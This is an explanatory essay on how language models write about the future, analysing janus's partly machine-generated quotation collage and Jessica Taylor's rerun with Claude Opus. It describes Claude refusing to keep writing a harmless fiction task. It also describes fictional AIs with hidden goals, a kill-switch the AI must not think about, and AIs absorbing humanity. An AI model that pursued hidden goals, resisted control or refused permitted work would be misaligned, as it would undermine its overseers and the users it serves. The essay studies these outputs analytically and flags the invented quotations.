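# How language models write about the future and about AI

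## How a language model continues a text about the future

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Repeatedly choosing one of those words, adding it to the text and running the program again produces writing of any length. This writing can take most forms that people use, including forecasts, chronicles of future years and stories about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it is striking enough that readers have wondered whether it contains information about the future, or only about the books and web pages the program learned from.

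### From predicting words to writing them

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, take the opening "so long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing a word at random with those odds. Suppose the draw yields "all". The program appends it and computes fresh probabilities for the longer string, in which "the" now has 0.77. The text that a person supplies at the start is the prompt, and whatever the model adds is the continuation, but the calculation treats the two alike: a word that the model has just produced bears on the next prediction exactly as if a person had typed it. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

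A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest word. Course slides from the University of Washington give the formula. The model computes a score s(w) for each candidate word w, and at temperature T the probability of drawing w is

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over all candidate words w′. At T = 1 the draw follows the learned probabilities. In the textbook's example, halving T lifts "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to about 0.02, while doubling T brings them to 0.35 and 0.15. As T approaches zero the program simply takes the likeliest word every time. The slides continue "The city of Paris is" in several ways. Always taking the top word gives "the capital of France"; unrestricted sampling gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", which is a caricature for a modern model but makes the point. A common compromise, nucleus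 sampling, draws only from the likeliest words that together hold, say, 90% of the probability. Two people can therefore give one model the same prompt and get quite different futures, and the settings partly decide how different.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which a program works through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting well takes knowledge: a model has to learn arithmetic to finish "The square root of 4 is", and literary history to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. But training rewards only matching the text, so a false statement is the better prediction where people usually write it.

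A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Base models are awkward to use because they wander and repeat themselves, so researchers often sample from them with a method that counters this, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) did when it compared stories with explanations on the same topics. The chatbots most people know have also had post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant with a character and rules. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an earlier, intermediate method that got a base model to act like an assistant through the prompt alone. The prompt placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model continued the pattern. Post-training changes the model itself by reinforcing the replies its developers prefer.

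### A date that no training document really has

Every model has a training cutoff, the date at which its training text stops. Suppose the cutoff falls in 2026 and the prompt is a heading that reads "2031". The training text contains many documents with that date in them, all written by people in 2026 or earlier. They include economic projections, novels, company prospectuses, spoof front pages, and documents in which someone mistyped 2013. None of them records what happened in 2031, so the model can base its continuation only on the kinds of human writing that contain future dates.

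*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains this by comparing the process that produces a language model's data to a camera. Events lead people to write things, the writing reaches the internet, and a developer collects it. The model predicts what this camera will show. Given a future date, the most likely result may well be an article written now that claims to come from later. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of the time mostly produced such articles. They noticed that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, tended to use "today" for the actual present even when instructed to write from a future year.

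Hubinger and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They showed text-davinci-002, a model of the same generation, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted under an earlier date, even when nothing else in the article indicated its year. But the results were inconsistent. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of heavy snow in New York in July. The researchers concluded only tentatively that the model treated text about the future as fiction, and they dropped another example that used a future date because they were no longer sure the effect was real. This evidence is weak and concerns models now several generations old, but the argument from the training text does not depend on it.

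Training text spans many years, however, so a model could in principle learn how news writing changes with its date and carry the trend past the cutoff. Hubinger and colleagues thought developers could encourage this by training on documents in order of date, or by labelling each document with its true date and web address, so that "2031" in the label would mean the publication date rather than a date someone had put in a title. The essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* makes a similar proposal. It complains that a user who asks a chatbot for news from 2030 cannot tell whether it is extrapolating, borrowing from science fiction or trying to please. Labels would narrow this down, but the essay concedes that a model trained with them would have seen no example from 2030 and could still be drawing on science fiction.

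Putting an earlier date in a prompt also has limits. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested whether a prompt could make a model answer as though its cutoff were earlier. This worked fairly well for direct questions about later events, but poorly when the later knowledge was only causally connected to the question. A date changes what a model writes much more readily than it changes the knowledge the model draws on. This also matters for the separate problem of which year a model assumes it is.

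### How a prompt selects a kind of document

Supplying a prompt changes the probabilities of everything that might follow, and this is conditioning. A date, a genre or an author's name can each do it. A useful way to picture the effect is to suppose that the model first weighs up what kind of document it has in front of it and then predicts as that kind of document would go on:

P(next text | prompt) = Σ P(kind | prompt) × P(next text | kind, prompt),

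where the sum runs over the kinds of document and the upright bar means "given". A continuation is probable if a likely kind of document would contain it.

In an example with illustrative numbers, a prompt could open either a report about the future or a piece of fiction, and the starting weights are 0.6 for report and 0.4 for fiction. Any given quotation has a 0.01 chance of being lyrical in a report and a 0.05 chance in fiction. When a lyrical quotation appears, multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for report and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020 for fiction. Fiction's share is now 0.020 / 0.026, or 77%. A second lyrical quotation raises it to 94%.

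| Lyrical quotations so far | Weight on report | Weight on fiction | Chance that the next quotation is lyrical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 23% | 77% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 6% | 94% | 4.8% |

Each lyrical quotation multiplies the odds of fiction by five, so five of them multiply the odds by 3,125. This compounding could lead a model to continue a long page of dated quotations that runs into future years, such as the collage assembled by the pseudonymous researcher janus, as fiction.

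Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this formula in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain why a model shown "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In place of the kinds of document in the example above, they used hidden "concepts" that govern how a text runs. They proved that if the concepts differ enough, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the examples accumulate. The proof holds even though the prompt as a whole is an improbable document, as a list of quotations also is. Ordinary biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the inference succeeds only if each example provides more information about the concept than the odd format obscures. The proof assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly, and the experiments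 used a small artificial dataset. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes model output in the same terms. For a real model, the formula is best taken as a good approximate description, and nobody has found a list of document kinds and their weights inside one.

A few words in a heading can greatly change the continuation. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, a successor to the model in their newspaper test, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The continuation began by denying that any single solution existed, as most real articles under such a title probably would. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front, after a research group in the field, the continuation claimed to present a full solution but still offered only generalities.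 Conditioning on a document that claims to solve the problem had produced only the claim. Likewise, a prompt that promises a true account of 2031 produces a text that claims to be one.

The model's own words join the context, so they also shift the weights on fiction and report. One lyrical line, drawn by chance, makes the next more likely, but the average weight on fiction does not change. In the example, a lyrical quotation comes up 2.6% of the time and raises that weight from 40% to 77%. Any other quotation, which comes up 97.4% of the time, lowers it to 39%, so the average stays at exactly 40%. A long text eventually settles into one kind or the other, becoming fiction in about 40% of runs and a report in the rest. This balance holds only if the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Sampling at a low temperature upsets it, and so does a person who keeps only the lyrical continuations.

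*Shaking the foundations* (2021) identifies an error in this loop, which it calls self-delusion. The model treats every word in the text as evidence about the hidden circumstances in which it was written, including words the model itself drew at random, which are not evidence of this kind. The error does no harm in a story, which has no hidden facts to get wrong and only needs to stay consistent with itself. But if the model is writing a forecast and happens to sample "the treaty collapsed in 2029", it will treat the collapse as established in everything that follows, and the later paragraphs will look like independent support for a claim it drew at random.

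### Simulators

The best-known general account of what base models do is janus's essay *Simulators*. Astral Codex Ten's blog post about it, *janus simulators*, dates the essay to September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Until then, writers on AI safety had mostly discussed systems that pursue goals, answer questions or carry out commands. janus argued that a base model is none of these, though it can be made to resemble any of them. In this account, the model has learned a rule for how texts unfold, and running the rule simulates the processes that write text, such as a novelist at work, a quarrel on a forum or a committee drafting a report. The essay compares the rule to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so the student's failure is not a failure of physics.

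When a language model continues a text with a prediction, the prediction should be attributed primarily to the forecaster the text implies. A better model may write a foolish forecaster more convincingly without making the forecasts more accurate. Marks and colleagues print a sample from a base model in which a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the job himself. Writing that scene requires some understanding of what both characters want, but it would be strange to attribute the man's ambition to the model.

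It is debatable how much a model has to simulate. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that simulating an author is enough, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They expect a capable model to represent much of the surrounding world too. If they are right, an invented chronicle of 2031 might contain some real reasoning about how one event leads to another, even as it follows the genre set by the prompt. They also list alternatives to their view, including the possibility that a language model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. Marks and colleagues extend the simulator idea to chatbots by treating the assistant as one more character, but they are unsure how complete this account is. The simulator idea describes the aim of pretraining well, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has achieved it.

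### What "the model's prior" can mean

In the worked example, the prior was the pair of weights 0.6 and 0.4. More generally, a prior is the set of probabilities a model gives to different continuations before the details of a particular prompt narrow them. People who say a theme is "in the model's prior" may mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others.

They may mean how often the theme occurs in the training text. Anyone with access to that text could count this without running a model. If most of its stories about AI end in revolt, that is evidence about the people who wrote them.

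Or they may mean what the model writes by default, without a prompt. A truly empty prompt is hard to arrange, since even "Actually," hints at a conversation, but Kwon and Zou (2026) came close in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They wrote 36 openings with no topic, including "Actually,", and collected 256,000 continuations from sixteen models. The topics differed sharply between model families. Programming and mathematics made up just over half of the output of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, while Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature, psychology and philosophy. These defaults are a poor guide to what a model knows. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, yet Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests. The defaults are also an uncertain guide to the training text, because all sixteen models had been through post-training,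 and leaving out the usual chat formatting does not undo its effects.

The last possibility is that the model writes as its default assistant character. When Kwon and Zou put the chat formatting back, the model often responded to the same openings with a short question about what the user wanted. An assistant asked for a story about AI will usually write one, but it writes as a character its developers have shaped. Post-training can also cause mode collapse, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time. Earlier training text still influences what the assistant writes. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic assistant, with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". The paperclip-making machine is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible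 that post-training had encouraged that goal, and think it far more likely that the model took it from the AI characters in its training text.

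## A collage of quotations that runs on into the future

The collage that janus assembled is one long web page of dated quotations. It opens in 8 A.D. with a passage from Ovid's *Fasti* in which the Roman god Janus talks about the weight that first words carry. It ends in 2026 with an unsigned passage in which physics has turned into a story. People wrote most of the first half, and a language model wrote most of the second, under made-up names and the names of real novelists, scientists and bloggers who never wrote the words. The only warning is the line "some quotes are apocryphal" at the top of the page.

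### From Ovid to 2022

Each entry has a year as its heading, followed by one or more passages, each with a name and usually a title beneath it. About fifty entries cover the period up to the end of 2022. The *Popol Vuh* comes after Ovid. In this creation story of the K'iche' Maya, the gods cloud the sight of the first people because their creations have become too much like gods. John Milton (1644) argues that books hold a living power. In his epitaph, Benjamin Franklin compares his body to the cover of an old book and promises a corrected edition.

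The twentieth-century passages are about machines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, describes a computer that works out its own rules of prediction from the statistics it has gathered. The statistician I. J. Good expects the first "ultraintelligent machine" to be built on a very large neural network and to handle language with great ease. Italo Calvino calls literature a game of combinations that a machine could play, but says the results matter only when they affect a human reader, who has an unconscious and a history. In the passages that follow, the speakers are fictional machines. They are Golem XIV, the supercomputer that lectures humanity in Stanisław Lem's book, and Wintermute, the AI in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*.

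From 2019, most of the quotations come from blogs and social media. Scott Alexander argues that learning to predict language amounts to learning about the world. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, foresees textbooks written for language models. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who in 2022 declared the company's LaMDA system sentient, recalls a conversation with it. Another entry for 2022 is attributed to LaMDA itself, with "purportedly" after the name.

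### Which entries a machine wrote

The page doesn't mark where the human writing ends. The usual dividing line, the start of 2023, is only approximate. Checking dates and titles shows that several attributions are wrong.

| Date on the page | Name and title on the page | The real person or work |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Anthony Burgess, "The Masks of the Prophet" | Burgess died in 1993 |
| 2021 | Anne Fadiman, "Ex Libris" | Fadiman's *Ex Libris*, a book of essays on reading, came out in 1998 |
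| 2023 | Mark Honigsbaum, "The Pandemic Century" | A 2019 history of disease outbreaks; the passage is about chattering machines |
| 2024 | Jo Walton, "Don't bite the sun" | A 1976 novel by Tanith Lee |
| 2025 | Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" | A magazine essay from 2000 |
| 2025 | David Graeber, "Graeber Understands Everything" | Graeber died in 2020 |
| 2025 | Edsger Dijkstra, "Final Blog Entry?" | Dijkstra died in 2002 |

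The quotations under all seven names are almost certainly invented, and two of them are in the supposedly human part. A few others in that part are doubtful but harder to check, such as a 2020 passage about the minds of Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates infecting a fictional version of themselves. The names and many of the titles are real, but the pairings and dates are unreliable, as one would expect of a program that has learned which names and titles tend to occur in this kind of writing and doesn't check who was alive in 2025.

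The page also includes human writing from after 2022. The longest entry for 2023 is an open letter to future AI systems by John David Pressman, who writes about language models. It discusses the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 and matches a lecture by Pressman on why cognitive scientists dislike such models. A short entry for 2024, written in capital letters and signed "doomslide", may also be human, since it has only a name under it and no title, like the page's social media posts by Karpathy and others.

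The evidence about which model wrote the rest is second-hand but consistent. The post accompanying Pressman's commentary on the collage, *Commentary On The Turing Apocrypha*, included a review of it by Claude Opus 4, which attributes the passages to code-davinci-002, with janus as curator. Code-davinci-002 was a 2022 OpenAI base model trained on prose and computer code up to 2021. OpenAI built text-davinci-002, the model in Hubinger and colleagues' newspaper test, on top of it. The collage is undated. Its entries for 2022 include an interview that Lemoine gave that June, and Pressman's letter must have been added after February 2023, so janus probably put the page together over months or longer.

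janus gave a fuller account of a companion piece, *language ex machina*, an essay that code-davinci-002 wrote about a year before its publication. The starting prompt was one heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the symbol that opens a block quotation. janus picked the continuations in Loom, a program for branching a text and choosing among the branches, and made occasional small edits. Since the prompt ended on a quotation mark, the essay is full of quotations, and some of them are as unreliable as those in the collage. One invented Feynman passage carries the source "Appendix F to *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*". Feynman did write an Appendix F, but to the official report on the *Challenger* disaster. The famous line that the real is the rational appears under the name of the mathematician Georg Cantor, though it belongs to the philosopher Hegel.

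janus warned readers at the outset that not everything in the essay was true and that many of the links led nowhere, but asked them to trust that each passage was there for a reason. One reader declined. In a comment on *language ex machina*, this reader wrote that after the fake Feynman quotation and the fake links there was no ground for believing anything else in it, including a story about ancient Greeks who trained a goose to peck at numbers. The objection is fair as far as facts go, and it applies to the collage as well. A passage there may be interesting, but the name under it adds no authority.

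Machine-generated quotations attributed to famous people were circulating before the collage. Garson O'Toole, who traces the origins of quotations, raised the subject on the American Dialect Society's mailing list in December 2021. Shapiro (2021), in *Computer generated quotations*, replied that some of the examples were much more banal than anything Dorothy Parker or Nietzsche would have said. Anthropic's later *system prompts*, the standing instructions for its chatbot, tell Claude to avoid persuasive writing that attributes fictional quotations to real public figures. A base model has no such rule, and to continue a list of attributed quotations it has to supply a name for each one.

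### What the format does

Suppose a model has reached the end of an entry for 2022. The next line could be another passage for the same year or a new heading. Every heading so far has been later than the one before, and the page has not skipped a year since 2018. If the next line is a heading, it is therefore very likely to be "2023", even if nobody asks for a prediction.

The dates get closer together as the collage goes on. The first six headings cover more than 1,900 years, from 8 A.D. to 1919. The last five before the turn cover only 2018 to 2022, and each has several entries. This makes history seem to speed up, although it may only reflect how much more was being written about language models by then. After the turn, about 45 entries fall under just four headings, and several from 2026 carry an exact day: May 23, June 2, July 25, August 1 and August 13. After that the dates stop. A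 model could arrive at this by extending the pattern, but stories about runaway technology also usually go this way.

The training text of code-davinci-002 stopped in 2021, so the genuine posts from 2022 in the prompt came from the future for the model, though not for janus. The prompt therefore contained examples of "future" entries before the model had generated any. Those examples included an engineer who believed a chatbot had a soul and a text supposedly written by the chatbot.

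Each name stands below its passage, so a model working from top to bottom writes the passage first and then finds a name to suit it, unless a person has typed the name in beforehand. This may be why the invented Dijkstra passage, a chatty first-person story about a talking program, sounds nothing like Dijkstra, an austere computer scientist. A famous computer scientist's name is a reasonable attribution for such a story. Names do affect the text that comes after them. Early attributions such as "Golem XIV (Stanislaw Lem)" establish that a machine can be quoted on equal terms with its author, and once the essayist Gwern Branwen has appeared with a genuine passage in 2019, the model can reuse that name.

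By 2023, the choice of passages leaves little doubt that this page is a visionary anthology about language and AI. An ordinary dictionary of quotations covers love, money, war and the weather, while nearly all of the fifty entries here concern words, books, recordings or thinking machines. Each passage can be weak evidence, because the odds multiply, as they did with the lyrical quotations. If each were only 1.2 times as likely to appear in such an anthology as in an ordinary collection, fifty of them would multiply the odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. This figure is illustrative and somewhat too high, because passages picked by one person are not independent pieces of evidence.

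Many of the passages also describe something close to the model reading them, most obviously Wiener's predictor and Calvino's literature machine. After so much text about machines that write, the next passage could easily be a machine's description of itself, and a model can predict this without knowing anything about its own situation.

### Themes of the later entries

In several of the machine-written entries, a text brings about what it describes. The invented author Synchronomancer writes in a 2023 passage that "everything you write is a boundary condition for some observer", and promises that people become real once someone persuades them that they are. The idea already appears in the human half, in a genuine quotation from the web series *Petscop* (2019) where the speaker tells the listener that whatever they say will become the truth.

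Separate minds also merge. In the invented Dijkstra entry, the narrator asks a program whether it will kill him, and it answers, "don't worry everyone becomes me". By then he suspects that the program is already writing parts of his account in his voice. This idea also has precedents earlier on the page. The priest and philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined thought covering the earth in a single envelope, and the novelist Olaf Stapledon wrote of a cosmic spirit that appeared to each world in its own likeness.

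In other entries, characters and machines know that someone is writing or watching them. In "Pronoia Monolith", by the apparently invented Jen Collin, a factory worker rents time on a dream-box whose creatures have learned that they exist only in dreams and start to address the person watching. An obvious forerunner is a real 2019 story by ctrlcreep, narrated by a sentence that worries about the sentences that came before it and the ones that will follow.

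The collage is less solemn than a summary of its themes suggests. In an invented column under the name of the sportswriter Jon Bois, a man pays for a machine to write fiction for him and finds that a few of the pieces are what he had always wanted to write. Another entry describes GoofySpeak, a browser plug-in that gives television characters lines explaining their hidden motives, then explains its own explanations until nobody can follow them. An invented essay dated December 8, 2025 and signed with the name of the journalist Dan Sinker tells readers that there used to be a form of writing called the essay.

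### The story of Mu

The longest thread in the machine-written part follows an AI called Mu. Mu is the name of the Greek letter µ, which appears alone between some of the passages. It is also the master's answer in a well-known Zen koan when a monk asks whether a dog has the Buddha-nature, and it means roughly "no" or "not".

The story begins under 2025, with an invented essay attributed to Gwern Branwen. It is set at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a real nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that worked on how to keep a superhuman AI safe. The fictional MIRI has shrunk to three researchers at an augmented-reality table and a fourth chained to a weapon called the deathshell. They work with a mind called Mu, which is meant to raise humanity's chance of survival and searches the multiverse for solutions to problems the staff give it. The deathshell is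 supposed to stop Mu if it turns on humanity, so Mu is forbidden to think about the trigger. The founder, "EY", sees the difficulty, since telling a mind not to think about elephants rarely works. The essay places these events about twenty-five years after MIRI's founding, which matches the 2025 date.

By June 2026 Mu is writing poetry. A frightened colleague, Lev Wu, admires the poetry, considers destroying Mu while it is still a "good child", and puts off the decision for a month. In the next instalment, another invented piece under Branwen's name, Mu publishes philosophical fairy tales for people but produces most of its work for future AIs. It reads its own records like a book and simulates abandoned ideas to look for their faults. In a log for July 25 it writes a letter to itself. The letter vanishes, but someone or something has already copied it.

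An invented *New York Times* report for August 1 then describes Elon Musk reaching an agreement with AI leaders and Chinese officials that all AI source code must be free. According to the report, the agreement began as a joke posted on Twitter during a sleepless night: "intellectual property is slavery".

In the last long instalment, an unnamed narrator has come to believe that Mu is rewriting history through him. He argues with a character called Gwern, who objects that a theory cannot be tested if it alters the evidence. Gwern then produces a sheet of paper. According to one side, the reader is a player trapped in a dump for dangerous information and must reason his way out. The other side has a message that Mu is hidden in every possible universe. Asked where he found the sheet, Gwern replies that it was already there. In the commentary, Pressman treats the story as a horror version of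 Hegel's idea that history is the process by which a universal mind comes to know itself.

The Mu story is fairly impressive as long-range writing for a 2022 model, even allowing for the person who chose what to keep. The institute, the founder and the AI persist over many pages, and small details come back, though sometimes changed. The August report attributes the joke about intellectual property to Musk, but in the last instalment the narrator remembers tweeting it himself. This would be a mistake in a realistic novel, but the plot can absorb it because the narrator already believes that somebody is changing the past. The premise therefore suits a model that is good at picking up earlier phrases but less reliable about who said them.

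Nearly the same phrase appears in both the human and the machine text. The narrator cries "Transformer, you have won", referring to the type of neural network behind language models, and in Pressman's 2023 letter people cry "World-spirit, you have won". One probably borrowed from the other. If the Mu passage came first, a person was already imitating the model when the letter was written, and the page includes that imitation.

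### Taylor's rerun with Claude Opus

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had once worked at MIRI, gave the first part of the collage to Claude, a different kind of model. Taylor had already written *Is Claude a mystic?*, about a text adventure called "Banana Quest" that Claude had run, which began as comedy and drifted into spirituality. The Golden Banana of Wisdom channeled the energy of the jungle, and the player had to restore harmony among storms, fires and floods. The spiritual tone came and went, and it differed from the darker material that janus and Pressman had been reporting. Taylor wanted to see what Claude would do with janus's prompt.

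The model was Claude Opus, then Anthropic's most capable assistant. Taylor gave it the entries up to 2022 and asked it to "Write more quotes for more years, starting from 2023." Taylor asked it to continue after each batch, then published the whole run with a comment on each passage.

The early entries stay close to 2023. Claude wrote of people fusing with AI, of models that speak for everyone because they have learned from everyone's writing, and of the power of large amounts of data. One entry describes public reports of AI systems that seem conscious. Claude then writes in the first person as itself, claiming an inner life and a sense of its own agency. Taylor thought this was uncommon in normal use and suggested that a page of prophecies might allow more freedom because it is an indirect literary form. To Taylor, the self-description read roughly like that of an uploaded human who had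 become convinced of being a language model. The prompt had already set a precedent by including passages in which Golem XIV and LaMDA speak as machines.

Soon the entries describe future events as if they had already happened. Strange habits spread from one AI to another, and optimisers pursue alien goals. People hand over their decisions a few at a time, and the AIs link up and converge on what reason requires of them. The entries are inconsistent about speed. In one passage AI gradually becomes part of ordinary life, and in a later one it suddenly leaves humanity behind. Humans appear as midwives to the new minds, which then mostly withdraw into a world of their own.

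The story then centers on a hive mind. A figure called the Herald invites people to give up their separate selves and join it. Some resist and try to keep pace with drugs, meditation and technology. Wintermute, borrowed from the 1984 entry in the prompt, teaches rebels to exploit glitches in the machines, with the help of something called a "Mu-Koan". But the rebellion ends up drawing the very people who would have refused the Herald into the hive mind.

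By the time the minds have spread between galaxies, they face an enemy called a "basilisk". The name comes from Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which merely hearing about a certain future AI exposes a person to its threats. In Claude's version, the basilisk is a pattern of information that takes over any mind that reads it, so the other minds quarantine infected travellers. A book called the Codex Obscura catalogues such patterns, which seems to offer a defence, but it also teaches that mathematics and experience are equally ghostly and that signs lead "precisely nowhere". The last entries are about the empty set and the void, and call on the reader to dissolve into it.

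When Taylor asked for more, Claude refused, answering as an assistant instead of supplying more quotations. Taylor thought it had noticed the dark turn and censored itself, perhaps because of its post-training. That is plausible, but we can't check it from this run. A base model would have had no assistant character to return to, and would have continued for as long as someone kept sampling.

| | The collage | Taylor's rerun |
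|---|---|---|
| Model | code-davinci-002 (reported), a base model | Claude Opus, an assistant |
| Seed | Mostly human quotations; the exact starting text is unknown | The collage's entries up to 2022, including some that look invented |
| Instruction | None reported; the model continues the page | A request for quotations from 2023 on, then repeated requests to continue |
| Selection | janus chose and arranged the passages | One run, published whole |
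| Main themes | Text that becomes real, merging minds, self-aware writing, Mu | AI in daily life, hive minds, resistance, the basilisk, the void |
| Ending | Reality becomes a dream in 2026 | Claude refuses to go on |

The shared seed at least partly explains the shared themes, but "Mu" is harder to explain. Claude did not get the word from Taylor's prompt, which ended with 2022, because the Mu story belongs to 2025 and 2026. The collage, or discussion of it, may have been in Claude's training text. Claude may equally have taken the word from Zen, as thousands of human writers have. Its placement of "Mu" next to "Koan" suggests Zen, but one word is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

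Taylor thought the seed did not account for everything, because Claude seemed to lean towards these subjects and to dwell on them more as the run went on. Later experience at Anthropic gives this some support. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls setting up open-ended conversations between copies of Claude for other purposes and finding similar spiritual material in them. He and a colleague had seen such transcripts online without knowing quite what they were, and did not expect them in ordinary experiments where no one had supplied Ovid, Lem or LaMDA.

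## Five readings of what such texts show

Readers of the collage and of Taylor's rerun have interpreted them in five ways. The library reading is that a machine has shuffled human science fiction. The prompter reading is that the texts mainly show the taste of the person at the keyboard. The model reading is that the recurring themes come from the model itself, and the forecast reading is that the invented futures contain real information about what is coming. People who take the cause reading care less about where the writing comes from than about what happens when later models train on it.

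### The library reading

One commenter on Taylor's post compared Claude's prophecies to the work of a bright person who had read a huge amount about AI and science fiction and then taken a lot of drugs or lost most of their memory. The commenter thought the text would have been more stimulating to someone who had read less of that material.

Taylor's own notes on the run support this view. In them, Taylor compares the hive mind that absorbs humanity to an ending of the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, and the AIs that outgrow people to those in the film *Her*. The Codex Obscura reminded Taylor of the Necronomicon, the forbidden book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Taylor also complained that the metaphysics was not weird enough, because people had already thought of its ideas, such as ego death and the void.

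The statistician Shalizi makes the fullest theoretical case in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Shalizi points out that a model has to answer prompts that never occur in its training text, so it must learn which contexts to treat as alike. Statisticians call this smoothing. By pooling what usually follows similar pages, a model can continue a page headed "2031" that nobody has written before. Shalizi concludes that large models have learned nearly all the formulas, tropes and stereotypes in our culture. These include a joke in which someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a god and it answers, "There is now." People have told it since the 1950s.

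Models can recombine the library without copying it. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare models to market prices, which condense what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and lose most of the detail. Models also condense human writing, but they can rework it too, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. A new sentence from a model therefore isn't evidence against this reading. Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be least accurate about situations that are rare or missing in their training text, and the future is an extreme case.

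The argument's two premises are hard to dispute. A base model can get its material only from the prompt and the training text, and its training rewards it only for matching that text. The same researchers also deny that models are agents, and Shalizi adds that models do not reason or plan. These claims are much more contestable, and the library reading does not need them.

The weakness of this reading is that it fits almost anything. So much writing exists that a determined reader can find an earlier text resembling nearly any passage, so a resemblance proves little. A researcher with the right access to a model and its training text can apply a stricter test by tracing an output back to individual documents and their authors, as Farrell and Shalizi point out in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Another test is to leave the supposed sources out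 of the training text, as builders of vintage models do when they train only on text from before a chosen date.

### The prompter reading

According to the prompter reading, a model produces a particular story because a person chose it, first by writing the prompt and then by picking among the continuations. The training data doesn't explain why that story appeared, because it contains every kind of story.

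janus is the best witness for this. Replying to an admirer of the companion essay, janus said that most of its ideas were janus's own, or too similar to be an accident, even though janus had written almost none of the words and had never told the model about the ideas. In another comment on *language ex machina*, janus claimed to have kept only text that was revelatory in some way, because weaker text would also have harmed the generations that followed.

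Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose 5% of a model's continuations are eerie. Someone who generates four has a 19% chance of getting at least one eerie continuation (1 − 0.95⁴), and someone who generates twenty has a 64% chance. Once that continuation is in the prompt, later ones are more likely to be eerie too. People who read only the finished page can't tell how many dull continuations were discarded. One reader of machine-written samples asked how much of the effect was just people tirelessly searching the outputs for something that would impress and frighten their audience.

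janus also selected the seed's human quotations, choosing ones that seem in hindsight to anticipate language models. The page may seem to have been building towards a revelation since Ovid partly because its editor knew in 2022 what the revelation would be.

The essay's admirer made a more philosophical version of the argument, that creative thought consists of proposing ideas and criticising them. The model had only proposed ideas, while janus had chosen the subject and judged each result. janus agreed with this argument.

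But a person can only choose from what the model generates. Someone picking from four continuations at a time will almost never see a one-in-a-million continuation, so the model must have produced this kind of writing fairly readily, at least after this kind of seed. Taylor published a whole run without choosing among passages, and it still ended in the void. If the prompter reading is right, most of that must come from the seed, which already strongly reflected janus's taste.

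### The model reading

Taylor, who doubted that the seed explained everything, wrote that Claude would eventually "want" to talk at length about the mysteries of the void after almost any prompt. Taylor offered several possible reasons without choosing between them. Claude might be grappling with these problems as a human philosopher does, or pursuing some goal. Its post-training might have favoured such text, or science fiction might simply tend towards these ideas as a story goes on. The last explanation is the library reading, in which a tendency can be real without having started in the model.

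The modest form of the model reading is that each model's writing drifts toward particular themes. In Asterisk, Kyle Fish recalled conversations between copies of Claude that basically all went from consciousness and philosophy to spirals of gratitude and then to something like spiritual bliss. The two long conversations between Shanahan and an AI system examined in Shanahan and Singler (2024) also range over selfhood, Buddhism and the end of the world, but they are weaker evidence of drift because a person interested in these subjects was helping to steer them.

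Shalizi, who dismisses the idea that models have goals, mentions in a footnote a mechanism that would produce drift. A language model is a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the text the model can take in at once. As the model writes, its own words gradually push the prompt out of that text. If the chain is ergodic, the influence of the starting point fades, and the output settles into a fixed pattern of probabilities that belongs to the model, shaped by its training text and not chosen by any prompter. Shalizi jokes that returning to this pattern could count as a goal after all.

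Pressman's commentary on the collage makes the much bolder claim that a system that understands text as well as language models do might also come to understand how the text in front of it is being produced. Pressman argues that people used to treat words as mere pointers to meanings that lay elsewhere, but language models then recovered a great deal of meaning from patterns in text alone. Pressman regards this as changing our picture of the world as deeply as quantum mechanics did. The commentary describes models that, over a long enough passage, recognise their own influence on the page and begin to write about it.

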